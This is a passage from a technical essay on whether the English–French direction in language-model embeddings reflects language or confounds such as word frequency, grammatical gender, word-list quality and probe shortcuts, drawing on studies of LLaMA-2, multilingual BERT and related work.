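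If ten pairs in a list of 46 were identical, only the other 36 would provide useful evidence for the direction. The identical pairs would each have a leave-one-out projection of exactly zero, in the middle of the projections for random pairs. Removing them would leave only words that are spelled differently in the two languages, which exaggerates how separate the vocabularies are.

Some bilingual word lists include pairs that are spelled the same in both languages. One list from LISN, a computer science laboratory at Université Paris-Saclay, pairs "notable" with "notable" and "fortifications" with "fortifications", and includes names such as Melbourne. The filtering rules in Park et al. and Marinov et al. would not exclude identical pairs. Keeping only single-token words probably increases their share of the remaining pairs, because a French word is more likely to have its own token if English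 uses the same string.

### Words as ordered sets of vectors

Valois and colleagues propose a way to do without the filter. Under their frame representation hypothesis, a word with t tokens is the ordered sequence of its tokens' unembedding vectors:

W = (γ(w₁), γ(w₂), …, γ(wₜ))

"Princess" is then a sequence of two vectors, one for "prin" and one for "cess". Valois and colleagues call the sequence a frame if its vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

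Gemma 2 splits the English word "admit" into "ad" and "mit", and the Spanish word "mitad" (half) into "mit" and "ad". Averaging each word's two token vectors would give both words the same vector, but frames distinguish them because they preserve token order.

Valois and colleagues found that more than 99% of the words in the multilingual WordNet have linearly independent token vectors. The definition is therefore usable, but this result is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a few vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always independent. An exception is a word that contains the same token twice, as "bla-bla" might.

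The method represents a concept by averaging the frames of words that share it. The word groups come from WordNet, where one group can include the English "car" and the Spanish "coche". The method also uses concepts to guide what a model writes. At each step, it picks whichever of the few most likely next tokens best matches the chosen concept. In the paper's illustration, the candidates after "I like" are "beef", "football" and "fruits", and the method picks "fruits" when guided by a vegetarian concept.

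For English and French, the main advantage of frames is that they make nearly every translation pair usable, including long words, rare words and most verb forms. Frames can also distinguish "est" from "estuary", because "estuary" has further tokens. But the token "est" still has only one vector, whether it means "is" or begins an English word. "Table" has the same frame in both languages, so an identical pair still has a difference of zero. Capitals, accents, frequency and differences in meaning can still affect the average.

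Frames could also reintroduce a confound that the filter had removed. If an English word y has one token and its French translation has two, a and b, their frames have different sizes. Subtracting them requires some rule for the missing vector. Filling the gap with zero gives

(γ(a), γ(b)) − (γ(y), 0) = (γ(a) − γ(y), γ(b))

The second position then contains only a piece of the French word. French words split more often than English ones, so these pieces would come mostly from French, and the average would partly measure how many tokens a word has. Using only pairs with equal numbers of tokens would avoid this but exclude some of the extra vocabulary.

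The link to the model's predictions is also weaker, because the model scores b with a new context vector, as it does with "cess" in "princess". The difference between two frames therefore doesn't determine the log-odds between two words.

Frames seem to have had little influence on later word-pair experiments. Two years after Valois and colleagues proposed them, Marinov and colleagues still kept only single-token pairs and did not cite the hypothesis.

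## What does training on far more English than French do to the direction?

Training on far more English than French should make the English–French direction point partly from common words to rare ones, because nearly every French word on the list is much rarer in the training text than its translation. This common-to-rare part is probably too small to explain why the translation pairs point in similar directions. But Park and colleagues don't report how large it is, and their inner product could hide it.

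### The size of the imbalance

Meta's paper on LLaMA-2 reports that English made up 89.70% of the training text and French 0.16%, a ratio of about 560 to 1. That is still a lot of French, about 3.2 billion of the two trillion training tokens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about German and Chinese, and calls LLaMA-2 multilingual despite its English bias.

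Some recent open models were trained on a much more even mix of English and French. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) describes a model whose training text was about 33% English and 33% French.

If "maison" is as common in French text as "house" is in English text, LLaMA-2's training data contained "house" about 560 times as often as "maison". A model's scores are on a logarithmic scale, so the useful form of this ratio is the natural logarithm of 1/560, which is −6.3. The real gap varies from pair to pair and is smaller for French words that also appear in English text.

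### How frequency gets into the vectors

When the text so far gives few clues, a model's best guide to the next token is how common each token is. In *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2024) tested whether the unembedding vectors contain this information. They averaged each token's predicted probability over thousands of passages and fitted the logarithm of that average as a weighted sum of the numbers in the token's vector. The fit explained 86% to 89% of the variation in four models, including GPT-2 and GPT-J. Moving a token's vector along the fitted direction changed the token's average probability by roughly the intended factor, for increases and decreases of up to 20-fold.

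Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found much the same in newer models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They counted how often each token occurs in a large text collection and looked for one vector d such that

d·γ(y) ≈ log p(y) + constant

where p(y) is the token's share of the text. A single vector reproduced the frequencies well in every family. In Pythia, a set of models with published training checkpoints, it was absent at the start of training and appeared within a few thousand steps.

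Subtracting the equation for "house" from the one for "maison" removes the constant:

d·(γ(maison) − γ(house)) ≈ log [p(maison) / p(house)] ≈ −6.3

The same holds for the other pairs, so the average over 46 pairs should also be about −6.3. Common English words and their rarer synonyms differ in the same way but by less. If "bad" is five times as common as "terrible", the gap is −1.6.

The argument depends on the fit being good for French tokens, which is uncertain. Liu and colleagues used only the most frequent 70% of each vocabulary, and their text collection was mostly English, so they may have excluded some French tokens. The derivation by Cho and colleagues works best for tokens whose probability varies little between contexts, but "maison" is far more likely after French text than after English.

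Researchers disagree about how frequency affects the length of the vectors. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024), in *Zipfian Whitening*, argue that models trained with the usual softmax rule give frequent words longer vectors, but *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that less probable tokens tend to have longer ones. Length may be a poor measure here, because adding the same vector to every token's vector changes their lengths without changing the model's predictions or the differences between tokens.

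### Whether frequency can explain the agreement

We can estimate how good a leave-one-out result word frequency would produce on its own.

Under the causal inner product, the unit along each direction is the vocabulary's standard deviation, so two random tokens in LLaMA-2 typically differ by √(2 × 4,096), or about 90 units. If the tokens' log-frequencies have a standard deviation of 2, which is a reasonable guess for a vocabulary of this size, the log-frequency gap of 6.3 between "house" and "maison" is about 3.2 units.

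Now suppose that rarity is the only thing the French words have in common. When we leave one pair out and average the other 45, the parts peculiar to each pair shrink to about 90/√45, or 13.4 units. Adding the common part of 3.2 at a right angle gives a total length of 13.8. The projection of the missing pair is on average

3.2 × 3.2 / 13.8 = 0.74

The projections of random pairs scatter around zero with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Frequency alone would therefore shift the translation pairs by about half a standard deviation, so the two histograms would largely overlap. Park and colleagues found that the real pairs were substantially more aligned than random ones.

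The estimate is rough. Translations have similar meanings, so they probably differ less than two random words do. If we halve the parts specific to each pair, the shift grows to about one standard deviation, which would be easier to see but would still leave a lot of overlap. So the French words very likely have something in common besides being rare, although it could be spelling or the kind of text they come from.

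The estimate also suggests that the three invented pairs at the start, whose average mostly meant "common to rare", overstate the problem for the causal inner product. They may be closer to the truth for the ordinary inner product, which doesn't scale down the directions in which the vectors vary most. Cho and colleagues found that frequency lies mainly along those directions.

### What the frequency concept can show

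Park and colleagues built their frequency direction from 32 pairs of common and uncommon synonyms. They mention that its overlaps with unrelated concepts shrank under the causal inner product. They don't discuss its overlap with English–French, which each heatmap shows as a coloured cell without a number.

Even an exact number would be hard to interpret, because the covariance behind the causal inner product weights all 32,000 tokens equally. "The" counts as much as a scrap of computer code. Most of the tokens are English words, code or fragments of words.

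Park and colleagues chose this equal weighting because separable concepts may be correlated among words drawn from running text, which would break their independence assumption. They plot all the tokens to check that English–French and male–female are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, and the plot supports this.

The paper doesn't show the same plot for English–French and frequency, which are much less likely to be independent. A French token in LLaMA-2's vocabulary is probably rarer on average than an English one, because the algorithm that built the vocabulary processed far less French text. If so, knowing that a token is French tells us something about how common it is.

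A small example shows what goes wrong. Let the space have one axis for language and one for rarity, each with a variance of 1 over the vocabulary, and let the correlation between them be 0.5. The average French token then differs from the average English one by a multiple of (1, 0.5). The inverse of the covariance matrix is proportional to

[1, −0.5; −0.5, 1]

and the two inner products give these cosines with the rarity axis:

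| Direction | Ordinary | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Language only: (1, 0) | 0 | −0.50 |
| Language and rarity: (1, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0 |

If the word list has the same frequency gap between French and English as the whole vocabulary, the causal inner product makes an English–French direction that is contaminated by word frequency perpendicular to the frequency direction, but not one that is free of frequency. A low overlap with the frequency direction would therefore be weak evidence that the English–French direction is free of frequency. If other concepts are also correlated with frequency over the vocabulary, the same effect might explain part of the improvement that Park and colleagues saw when they switched to the causal inner product.

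Applying the vector d from Liu and colleagues directly is a safer check. In the example, d gives 0 for the language-only direction and 0.5 for the contaminated one, both correct. Finding d for LLaMA-2 would require only the model's stored vectors and a table of token counts.

### Weighting tokens by how often they occur

Yokoi and colleagues object to equal weighting in general. The causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the unembedding vectors, a standard adjustment that makes them vary equally in every direction, and then taking ordinary dot products. Whitening usually gives every word the same weight, even though "the" is more than a million times as common as "isotropy" in English. Yokoi and colleagues instead weight each word by its frequency when they calculate the mean and the covariance.

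They tested the change on a benchmark that compares a model's similarity scores for sentence pairs with people's ratings. GloVe is an older system of the same kind as word2vec.

| Vectors | Unadjusted | Equal weights | Frequency weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 46.2 | 52.2 | 66.9 |
| word2vec | 57.0 | 56.0 | 66.5 |
| BERT-base | 63.8 | 60.5 | 64.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | 60.8 | 61.3 | 65.6 |

Frequency weights did best every time, by a wide margin for the older systems. But Yokoi and colleagues didn't test concept directions, and a method that improves sentence similarity won't necessarily improve those too.

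Weighting words by frequency could make the problem worse for English and French. French words would receive about 0.16% of the weight in LLaMA-2, so the covariance would describe almost only how English words vary. Frequency weights would also bring back the correlations found in running text, which Park and colleagues wanted to avoid.

It might be better to estimate the covariance from English and French tokens matched for frequency. A token's language would then be independent of its rarity, as the theory behind the causal inner product requires. However, common English words would drop out, because hardly any French token is as frequent in LLaMA-2's training text.

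### English predictions in the middle layers

The imbalance also affects a model's internal processing of text, not just its stored word vectors. Wendler and colleagues studied this in LLaMA-2 in early 2024. They gave the model four translated words as examples and then a fifth word to translate, such as French "fleur" into Chinese. Like Saji and colleagues, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to earlier layers.

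In the 80-layer version, the first 40 layers gave no sensible answer. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the most likely word was the English "flower", although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became the most likely only in the last ten layers. The same order appeared when the output language was French, and in the two smaller versions of the model.

Wendler and colleagues found that most of what LLaMA-2's middle-layer vectors contain is unrelated to the next word. They suggest that these layers represent concepts in a form that happens to be closer to English words than to words in other languages, rather than translating everything into English first.

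*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) extended the work to free writing in four newer models. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English before the model produced them in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. In Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" mostly didn't. For Mandarin, about 71% of words appeared in English first in Gemma 2, which had the least multilingual training, and 41% in Aya 23, which had the most.

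The paper also reviews research that came to different conclusions. Some researchers found that models represent grammatical concepts in the same way across languages, which suggests that these representations aren't specific to any language. Others found that models trained heavily on Japanese have Japanese words in their middle layers. The Japanese result fits the idea that the dominant language of the training text determines which language appears in those layers.

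Token frequency could explain some of this without any special role for English. The logit lens compares "flower" and "fleur" by their unembedding vectors, and "flower" is a much more common token. If a middle-layer vector represented only the concept of a flower, with a slight tilt towards common words, the lens would score "flower" higher. Liu and colleagues found such a tilt in the final layer. It was strongest at the start of a passage, faded as the context became more informative, and stayed strong when they shuffled the tokens. They didn't measure it in the middle layers, so this explanation remains a guess.

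### Whether French is a departure from English

The −6.3 could reflect an English default or the rarity of French words. The frequency of "maison" is the share of text that is French multiplied by the frequency of "maison" within French. If "house" is equally common within English, the whole gap comes from the difference in the two languages' shares of the text. A model could store this gap as rarity, placing "maison" among uncommon words in general, or as language, treating English as the normal case and requiring some evidence before it moves to French, and either would give the right predictions.

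A finding by Liu and colleagues makes the second option more plausible. In the larger Llama models, whole words and word fragments form two separate branches, each with its own direction from rare to common. The researchers speculate that models have such defaults for various types of token. This idea would extend naturally to a French branch, though they don't discuss one.

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* contains some evidence that English is the default. The researchers asked for a country's capital in two languages and blended the internal vectors from the two prompts. Given the blend, the model usually still produced the right city, but tended to name it in English. An even blend should favour neither language if neither is the default.

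The English–French direction can't settle this by itself, because a difference between two points doesn't show which of them is the starting point. Several directions together can. As before, give each language an average word vector, and let the parts peculiar to each language be perpendicular with length one. The cosine between English→French and English→German then depends on the arrangement:

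| Arrangement | Cosine |
|---|---|
| All three languages equally distinct | 0.50 |
| English as the default, with French and German departing from it in unrelated directions | 0 |
| Equally distinct, with French and German also 2 units further along a rarity axis | 0.83 |

A default lowers the cosine and shared rarity raises it, so the two could cancel out if both were present. If English has a special position, the average cosine among contrasts that involve English should differ from the same average for Swedish or Italian. Park and colleagues have only one contrast that involves English, which is too few to test this. Marinov and colleagues computed 28 contrasts, and the seven that involve English are enough for the comparison.

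### Models trained on as much French as English

The most direct way to test the effect of the imbalance is to compute the direction in a model trained on equal amounts of French and English. Lucie-7B is a natural choice because it has about as many parameters as the LLaMA-2 model that Park and colleagues used. CroissantLLM was also trained on equal amounts of the two languages, but it has only 1.3 billion parameters. Both models are freely available, along with most of their training data. Neither Park and colleagues nor Marinov and colleagues included them.

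In these models the expected gap is log(1), or 0, rather than −6.3. The French word in a pair should be the rarer one about as often as the English word is, so frequency should mostly cancel in the average. If the translation pairs still agree as well as they do in LLaMA-2, frequency was not important to the result. If they agree clearly less well, frequency probably contributed more than estimated above.

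Each model has its own coordinates, so the angle between Lucie's direction and LLaMA-2's can't be measured directly. The comparison has to use quantities defined within each model, such as the leave-one-out projections or the direction's value of d. It should also use the same word pairs for both, which limits it to words that are single tokens in both models.

Lucie also differs from LLaMA-2 in other ways. Gouvert and colleagues trained it partly on French parliamentary amendments, political speeches and old books, and on American newspapers from historical archives. Its French and English training text may therefore differ in kind of writing as well as in language. The training data also includes sentences paired with their translations, so French and English words occur together more often than in ordinary text. Either of these could change the direction, regardless of how much of each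 language the model was trained on.

Training small models that differ only in their share of French would avoid these problems. Schäfer and colleagues, whose cloned-English experiments were described earlier, have trained models on different mixtures of two languages, but they measured other things.

Lucie's published checkpoints allow a test that takes fewer resources. Cho and colleagues found, as Liu and colleagues did, that models learn token frequencies very early in training. If the English–French direction in Lucie keeps changing long after the model has learned these frequencies, the later changes must come from something other than learning them. The checkpoints could also show whether translation pairs begin to agree as the model learns the frequencies or only afterwards.

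## Do translated word pairs mean the same thing?

Translated words rarely mean exactly the same thing, but most of the differences have little effect on the English–French direction. For example, "savoir" covers only part of what "know" means, but no other pair on a typical list has that mismatch, so averaging over the pairs nearly removes it. Grammatical differences are a bigger problem because they recur. Every French noun has a gender and English nouns have none, so adding more nouns to the list can't remove this difference.

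### Some imperfect pairs

"Know" has two usual translations:

| English | French |
|---|---|
| I know that she left | Je sais qu'elle est partie |
| I know Paris | Je connais Paris |

French uses "savoir" for facts and skills and "connaître" for people and places. A model's single vector for "know" covers both uses, so γ(savoir) − γ(know) includes a shift from knowing in general to knowing facts. The difference for "connaître" includes a shift in roughly the opposite direction.

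The verbs also differ in grammar. "Know" can follow "I", "they" or "to", but "savoir" is only the infinitive. French uses "sais" for "I" and "savent" for "they". Dictionaries list French verbs in the infinitive, so nearly every verb pair from a dictionary has this mismatch.

"Friend" has the opposite problem, because French uses "un ami" for a male friend and "une amie" for a female friend, while English uses one word for both.

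The two words in a pair can also differ in formality. English borrowed many words from French that now sound formal, such as "commence", while "commencer" is an everyday French verb. In a list with many such pairs, the English words would tend to be more formal than the French ones. False friends, words that look alike but differ in meaning, are less of a problem. "Librairie" means "bookshop", but a competent translator or dictionary would seldom pair it with "library".

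### Where the word pairs come from

Park and colleagues got their English–French list from ChatGPT-4, while Marinov and colleagues used the word2word lexicon. Choe, Park and Kim (2020) built that lexicon from translated film subtitles, including 41.8 million English–French sentence pairs.

Simply counting which words occur together doesn't work well, because "de" appears in the translation of almost anything. Choe and colleagues therefore subtract what the neighbouring words would predict:

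score(y given x) = p(y given x) − Σ p(y given x′) × p(x′ given x)

Here x is an English word, y is a possible French translation, and x′ runs over the other English words that occur with x. Suppose that "apple" occurs only with "the" and "juice", equally often:

| French word (invented numbers) | With "apple" | With "the" | With "juice" | Score for "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pomme | 70% | 0% | 10% | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 |
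| jus | 20% | 0% | 70% | 0.20 − 0.35 = −0.15 |
| de | 60% | 55% | 65% | 0.60 − 0.60 = 0 |

"Pomme" is chosen as the translation of "apple" because "apple" predicts it and the neighbouring words mostly don't. On a test of 1,500 words, the top translation was correct 83.6% of the time from English to French and 80.7% from French to English. With raw counts, only about 20% were correct.

Some of the lexicon's errors are odd. Its top translation of "whether" is "plaise", probably from subtitles such as "whether you like it or not" ("que ça vous plaise ou non"). It translates "spread" as "dispersez-vous", an order to a crowd. But it handles register well for the slang word "taule", ranking "slammer" first and the neutral "prison" fifth.

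For their Wikipedia test, Park and colleagues kept a word2word pair only if each word was the other's top translation. This removes errors that occur in only one direction. It also limits each English word to one French partner. The rule would probably pair "know" with "sais", which is common in subtitles, and exclude "connais". So it selects one sense of a word but doesn't make the two words equivalent. Marinov and colleagues mention only the single-token filter, so their lists may include more one-sided pairs.

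A language model or translation program given a single word has to choose a sense without context, and the resulting lists tend to contain dictionary forms. Park and colleagues translate "est" as "east", which is a dictionary sense, but in subtitles "est" would almost certainly be paired with "is". Neither Park and colleagues nor Marinov and colleagues report an error rate for these lists.

Published error rates for dictionaries also need some caution. Choe and colleagues took their test words from MUSE, a collection of automatically made bilingual dictionaries. In *Lost in Evaluation*, Kementchedjhieva, Hartmann and Søgaard (2019) audited MUSE test sets for five languages and found that a quarter of the entries were proper nouns and that many correct translations were missing. Names are easy to translate, so they inflate a lexicon's score, while missing translations lower it. If a quarter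 of the French test words were names and word2word got them all right, its accuracy on the rest would be (83.6 − 25)/75, or 78%. In the 2019 audit, removing the names widened the gap between the two best translation systems from 3.4% to 17.2%.

But a wrong translation does little harm to the direction, because the average doesn't depend on how the words are paired and "plaise" is still a French word. Errors would matter if they shifted the French list as a whole towards some topic or type of word.

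### How closely meanings align across languages

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured how similarly languages use translated words. They represented words for 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages with word vectors trained separately on each language's Wikipedia. For each word, they found its 100 nearest neighbours among these words in the same language, translated them, and checked whether the translations were similarly close to the word's own translation. The alignment score is the correlation between the two sets of similarities, averaged over both directions of translation.

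Their example is "beautiful" and "beau":

| English neighbour | Similarity to "beautiful" | French translation | Similarity to "beau" |
|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 0.55 | multicolore | 0.22 |
| love | 0.53 | aimer | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | fin | 0.20 |

The closest neighbours in English aren't especially close in French, so the score is low. Gender may be part of the reason. "Beau" is the masculine form and often means "handsome", while "belle" is the usual word for a beautiful woman.

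Averaged over languages, the scores varied widely:

| Concept | Alignment |
|---|---|
| Numbers, times and close relatives | 0.49 to 0.84 |
| Food | 0.42 |
| Dog | 0.37 |
| Water | 0.28 |
| Move | 0.14 |
| Feather, branch | 0.12 |

The low figures exaggerate the differences in meaning. When Thompson and colleagues compared English with itself, using vectors from two different text collections, the average alignment was only 0.53. Across 201 Dutch–English word pairs, alignment correlated with people's ratings of similarity at 0.33, rising to 0.60 when they averaged the words in each domain. Alignment was also higher between languages whose speakers have similar cultures, so English and French probably align more closely than the average pair of languages.

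Thompson and colleagues suggest that words for numbers and family members align well because they belong to tightly organised systems. But larger numbers aligned less well when languages build them differently, as with "eighty" and "quatre-vingts" (four twenties).

Later work supports the ranking of domains more than the scores of individual words. *Locally Measuring Cross-lingual Lexical Alignment* (Karidi, Grossman and Abend, 2024) compared several versions of the measure in 16 languages, including French. The versions correlated at only about 0.5 for single words, but at up to 0.93 for domains. *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that concrete meanings vary less across languages than abstract ones, while Thompson and colleagues found no link with concreteness. It is therefore unclear whether a concrete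 word like "house" is a safer choice for a word list than an abstract one like "freedom".

Choosing pairs for close meaning can worsen another confound, capitalization. When Karidi and colleagues used the same type of word vectors as Thompson and colleagues, the three best-aligned words were "March", "August" and "January". These have ideal French translations, but the French words are not capitalized. Number words such as "five" and "cinq" would avoid this problem.

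### Which mismatches average out

Averaging over a list of 46 pairs reduces the "savoir" mismatch to 1/46, or about 2%, of its original size. If the list also includes "connaître", the two mismatches with "know" largely cancel each other.

French gender contributes two parts to a noun's vector. One part fits the noun to the right article, so that a model can predict "maison" after "la" and "jardin" (garden) after "le". The other part makes both nouns fit after some French article, unlike "house" and "garden". Unlike the first, this part has the same sign in every noun pair, so averaging doesn't reduce it. Whether it counts as contamination is debatable, since gendered nouns are a feature of French.

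The other part is which gender the word has. It cancels out if masculine and feminine words are equally common on the list, but word lists seem to lean towards the masculine. Park and colleagues print "ami" and Thompson and colleagues use "beau", both masculine, and word2word ranks "exceptionnel" above the feminine "exceptionnelle" as a translation of "exceptional". Dictionaries also list French adjectives in the masculine. Nouns such as "maison" have a fixed gender, so the bias comes mainly from adjectives and words for people.

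Suppose that a list of 46 pairs has ten more masculine words than feminine ones, and that each word's gender moves it half as far as its language does. The average then has a masculine part of

10/46 × 0.5 = 0.11

compared with a language part of 1. This turns the direction by about 6°. If all 46 French words were masculine, the turn would be 27°. More pairs wouldn't help unless they improved the balance.

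### Are language and gender really perpendicular?

Park and colleagues give language and gender as an example of concepts that should be perpendicular, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. "Friend" doesn't fit this scheme so well:

| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | friend | friend |
| French | ami | amie |

The step from English to French is γ(ami) − γ(friend) in the masculine column and γ(amie) − γ(friend) in the feminine column. The two steps differ by γ(amie) − γ(ami), a difference in gender, so changing the language of a word like "friend" also means choosing a gender. Averaging the two columns would cancel that choice, but a rule that allows each English word only one partner prevents this.

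The near-right angle that Park and colleagues measured doesn't settle the question, because their male–female direction comes from 11 English word pairs, such as "actor" and "actress". It represents the difference between men and women, which is only loosely related to French grammatical gender. For example, "maison" ("house") is feminine but doesn't refer to anything female.

If the English male–female direction had a cosine of 0.3 with the French masculine–feminine one, the masculine tilt of 0.11 would produce an overlap of about 0.03 (0.11 × 0.3) with the English direction, which would look like zero on a heatmap that runs up to one.

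A better method would be to build a gender direction from French pairs such as "un" and "une" or "petit" and "petite", and measure its overlap with the English–French direction. If the gender direction runs from masculine to feminine, a negative overlap would mean that the English–French direction tilts toward the masculine. This requires only the model's stored vectors, but each word form must be a single token.

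### When one linear rule can translate words

A constant English–French direction would mean that a model stores translation as a simple shift, with the same vector added to every English word. Peng, Stevenson and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, studied a more flexible rule for word vectors trained separately in two languages:

French vector = A × (English vector) + b

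The matrix A can rotate and stretch the space, and b shifts it. They proved that a mapping has this form exactly when it preserves analogies. If "king" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "woman" in English, the same must hold for the four French translations.

Applied to the vectors of a single language model, the rule gives

γ(French word) − γ(English word) = (A − I) × γ(English word) + b

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The difference is the same for every possible word only if A = I. Otherwise, the average difference depends on which English words are on the list, so lists about food and travel could give different directions even if every translation were perfect.

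With A = I, the gender step must also be the same in both languages:

γ(reine) − γ(roi) = γ(queen) − γ(king)

This could be roughly true. But the corresponding equation for "friend" would be γ(amie) − γ(ami) = γ(friend) − γ(friend) = 0, which is false if the model distinguishes the two French words. No rule based on the English vector alone, linear or not, can produce two different French vectors from the single vector for "friend".

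Peng and colleagues tested their result on five types of analogy in 12 languages, including French. They compared how well the best linear map fitted each pair of languages with how well the two languages' vectors solved analogies. The rank correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.96 across 18 comparisons. These correlations are high, but the analogy scores come from each language separately, so a shared cause such as better training data could improve both measures. Peng and colleagues mention differences in grammar as one reason linear maps fail, as when one language marks plurals and the other doesn't.

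### Can consistency rule out these mismatches?

Marinov and colleagues argue that quirks of the word lists are unlikely to produce such consistent results. This argument works well for mismatches like the one between "know" and "savoir". Like French, German has two verbs for "know", "wissen" and "kennen", but it is hard to see how such accidents could make dozens of pairs agree across many contrasts.

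Comparing models works less well for grammar. French nouns have gender whichever model one tests, so agreement between models is not evidence against a gender component. English is the only one of the study's eight languages without grammatical gender, so seven contrasts are between a language with gender and one without, and the other 21 are between two languages with gender. The presence of gender can therefore affect the seven English contrasts in a consistent way.

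The other 21 contrasts are better evidence. French–Spanish pairs agree with one another even though both languages have masculine and feminine nouns, often with the same gender for the same meaning. Something besides the presence of gender must therefore make translation pairs agree, but gender could still be part of the English–French direction.

To test whether grammatical gender affects the English–French direction, one could compute the direction once from nouns and once from words without gender, such as "already" and "déjà" or "five" and "cinq". Random groups of the same sizes would provide the baseline, as in the test for accents. Nouns differ from these other words in more than gender, so French–Spanish pairs would be a useful control, since both languages have gender. If gender matters, splitting the list this way should change the English–French direction more than the French–Spanish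 one.

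## What do language-identity probes detect?

A language-identity probe detects any regular difference between a model's internal vectors for texts in different languages. The difference can come from common words, spelling or subject matter as easily as from a separate component for language. Comparing translated word pairs removes some of these confounds but not others, so this method can also detect differences that don't come from a separate language component.

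### Why high accuracy is easy to get

To build a probe, researchers run texts in known languages through a model, record an internal vector h for each text, and train a simple classifier on the vectors. For English and French, a linear probe usually has the form

P(French given h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training the probe adjusts its weights w and constant b but does not change the language model. If the probe then identifies the language of 99% of new texts correctly, the vectors contain enough information to tell the languages apart.

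The letters in a sentence also identify its language. Suppose that each pair of neighbouring characters, such as "th", shifts the log-odds by an average of 0.2 towards the right language (an invented figure). A sentence of 40 characters has 39 such pairs. If the pairs are independent, their shifts add up to 7.8, or odds of about 2,400 to 1. A program that counts letter pairs can therefore separate English from French almost perfectly without using grammar or meaning.

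A model's vectors would preserve this kind of information even if the model had learned nothing about languages. Its first step is to replace each token with a stored vector v. If h is the average of these vectors over a sentence of T tokens, then

w·h = (1/T) × Σ w·v(token)

The probe scores each token and averages the scores, so it is a word-counting classifier. It only needs different tokens to have different vectors. Later layers mix in context, but they don't have to discard token identity.

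In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) trained a linear probe to identify languages from averaged vectors from multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. They compared the probe with two baselines, fastText and langid.py, which identify a language from the text alone. They used the same Wikipedia sentences, in 73 languages, for all three.

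| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on multilingual BERT | 96.0% |
| fastText | 91.8% |
| langid.py | 90.1% |

Guessing would give 1.4%, so the text alone can explain most of the probe's success. On at least 4.2% of the sentences, the probe was right and fastText was wrong. This might reflect something deeper than spelling, or only multilingual BERT's earlier training on Wikipedia. Many of the errors probably involve closely related languages, so the text-only programs should do better still with English and French alone, leaving the probe hardly any room to improve on them.

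### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the answers itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, a language model older than BERT. They also trained probes to predict random tags. Each word was given one tag from the same set of 45, so "cat" might count as a verb every time it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between accuracy on the real tags and accuracy on the random ones selectivity.

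| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network is as accurate as the linear probe on the real tags, but it could have memorised nearly all of them. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% versus 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 versus 26.0), perhaps because a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

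Memorising would be a serious problem with short word lists. Park and colleagues' 46 pairs contain 92 words, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. With so many more dimensions than words, a linear probe can almost always fit any division of the list, including one that groups "house" with "avril" and "April" with "maison". Its accuracy on the training words therefore wouldn't show whether it had detected language, and it would have to be tested on new words.

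Random tags are a less useful control for language identity than for grammar. "Maison" is French wherever it occurs, so the real task, like the control, mostly gives each word one fixed label. High selectivity would show that the division into English and French is easier to learn than a random one, but not whether this is because of accents, the words that French words appear with, or a component for French.

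*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises random tags on other grounds. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but the control task always gives it the same tag, so the task is pure memorisation and unlike natural language. The paper agrees that probes need some kind of control, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends selectivity.

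A control aimed at one suspected shortcut would be more informative. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal vector taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. Vectors from early steps work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the step. The paper therefore also trained control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same step. The real probes scored an average of 0.26 to 0.28 higher than the controls, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, so they were using more than the step.

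The equivalent for English and French would be to group words by how French a letter-counting program rates their spelling, then shuffle the language labels within each group. "Boutique" in an English sentence might then share a group with ordinary French words. A probe that used only spelling would do about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones. Verma and colleagues instead controlled for spelling by changing the script, and most of the language-associated units changed with it.

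### Subtracting each language's average

Research on multilingual encoders, the BERT-like models that came before today's text generators, offers a more specific answer to what probes detect. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) took 5,000 English sentences with their German translations and averaged the differences between the paired sentence vectors, much as Park and colleagues later did with words. They added this average to each English vector and looked for the nearest German vector. In all but the lowest layers, that vector belonged to the right translation more than half the time, compared with 0.02% for a random choice.

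This suggests that a sentence vector is roughly a language part plus a meaning part. Pires and colleagues also found that the model didn't depend on shared tokens to connect languages. They trained it to recognise names in one language and tested it in another, and it scored between 40% and 70% even when the two languages shared almost no tokens.

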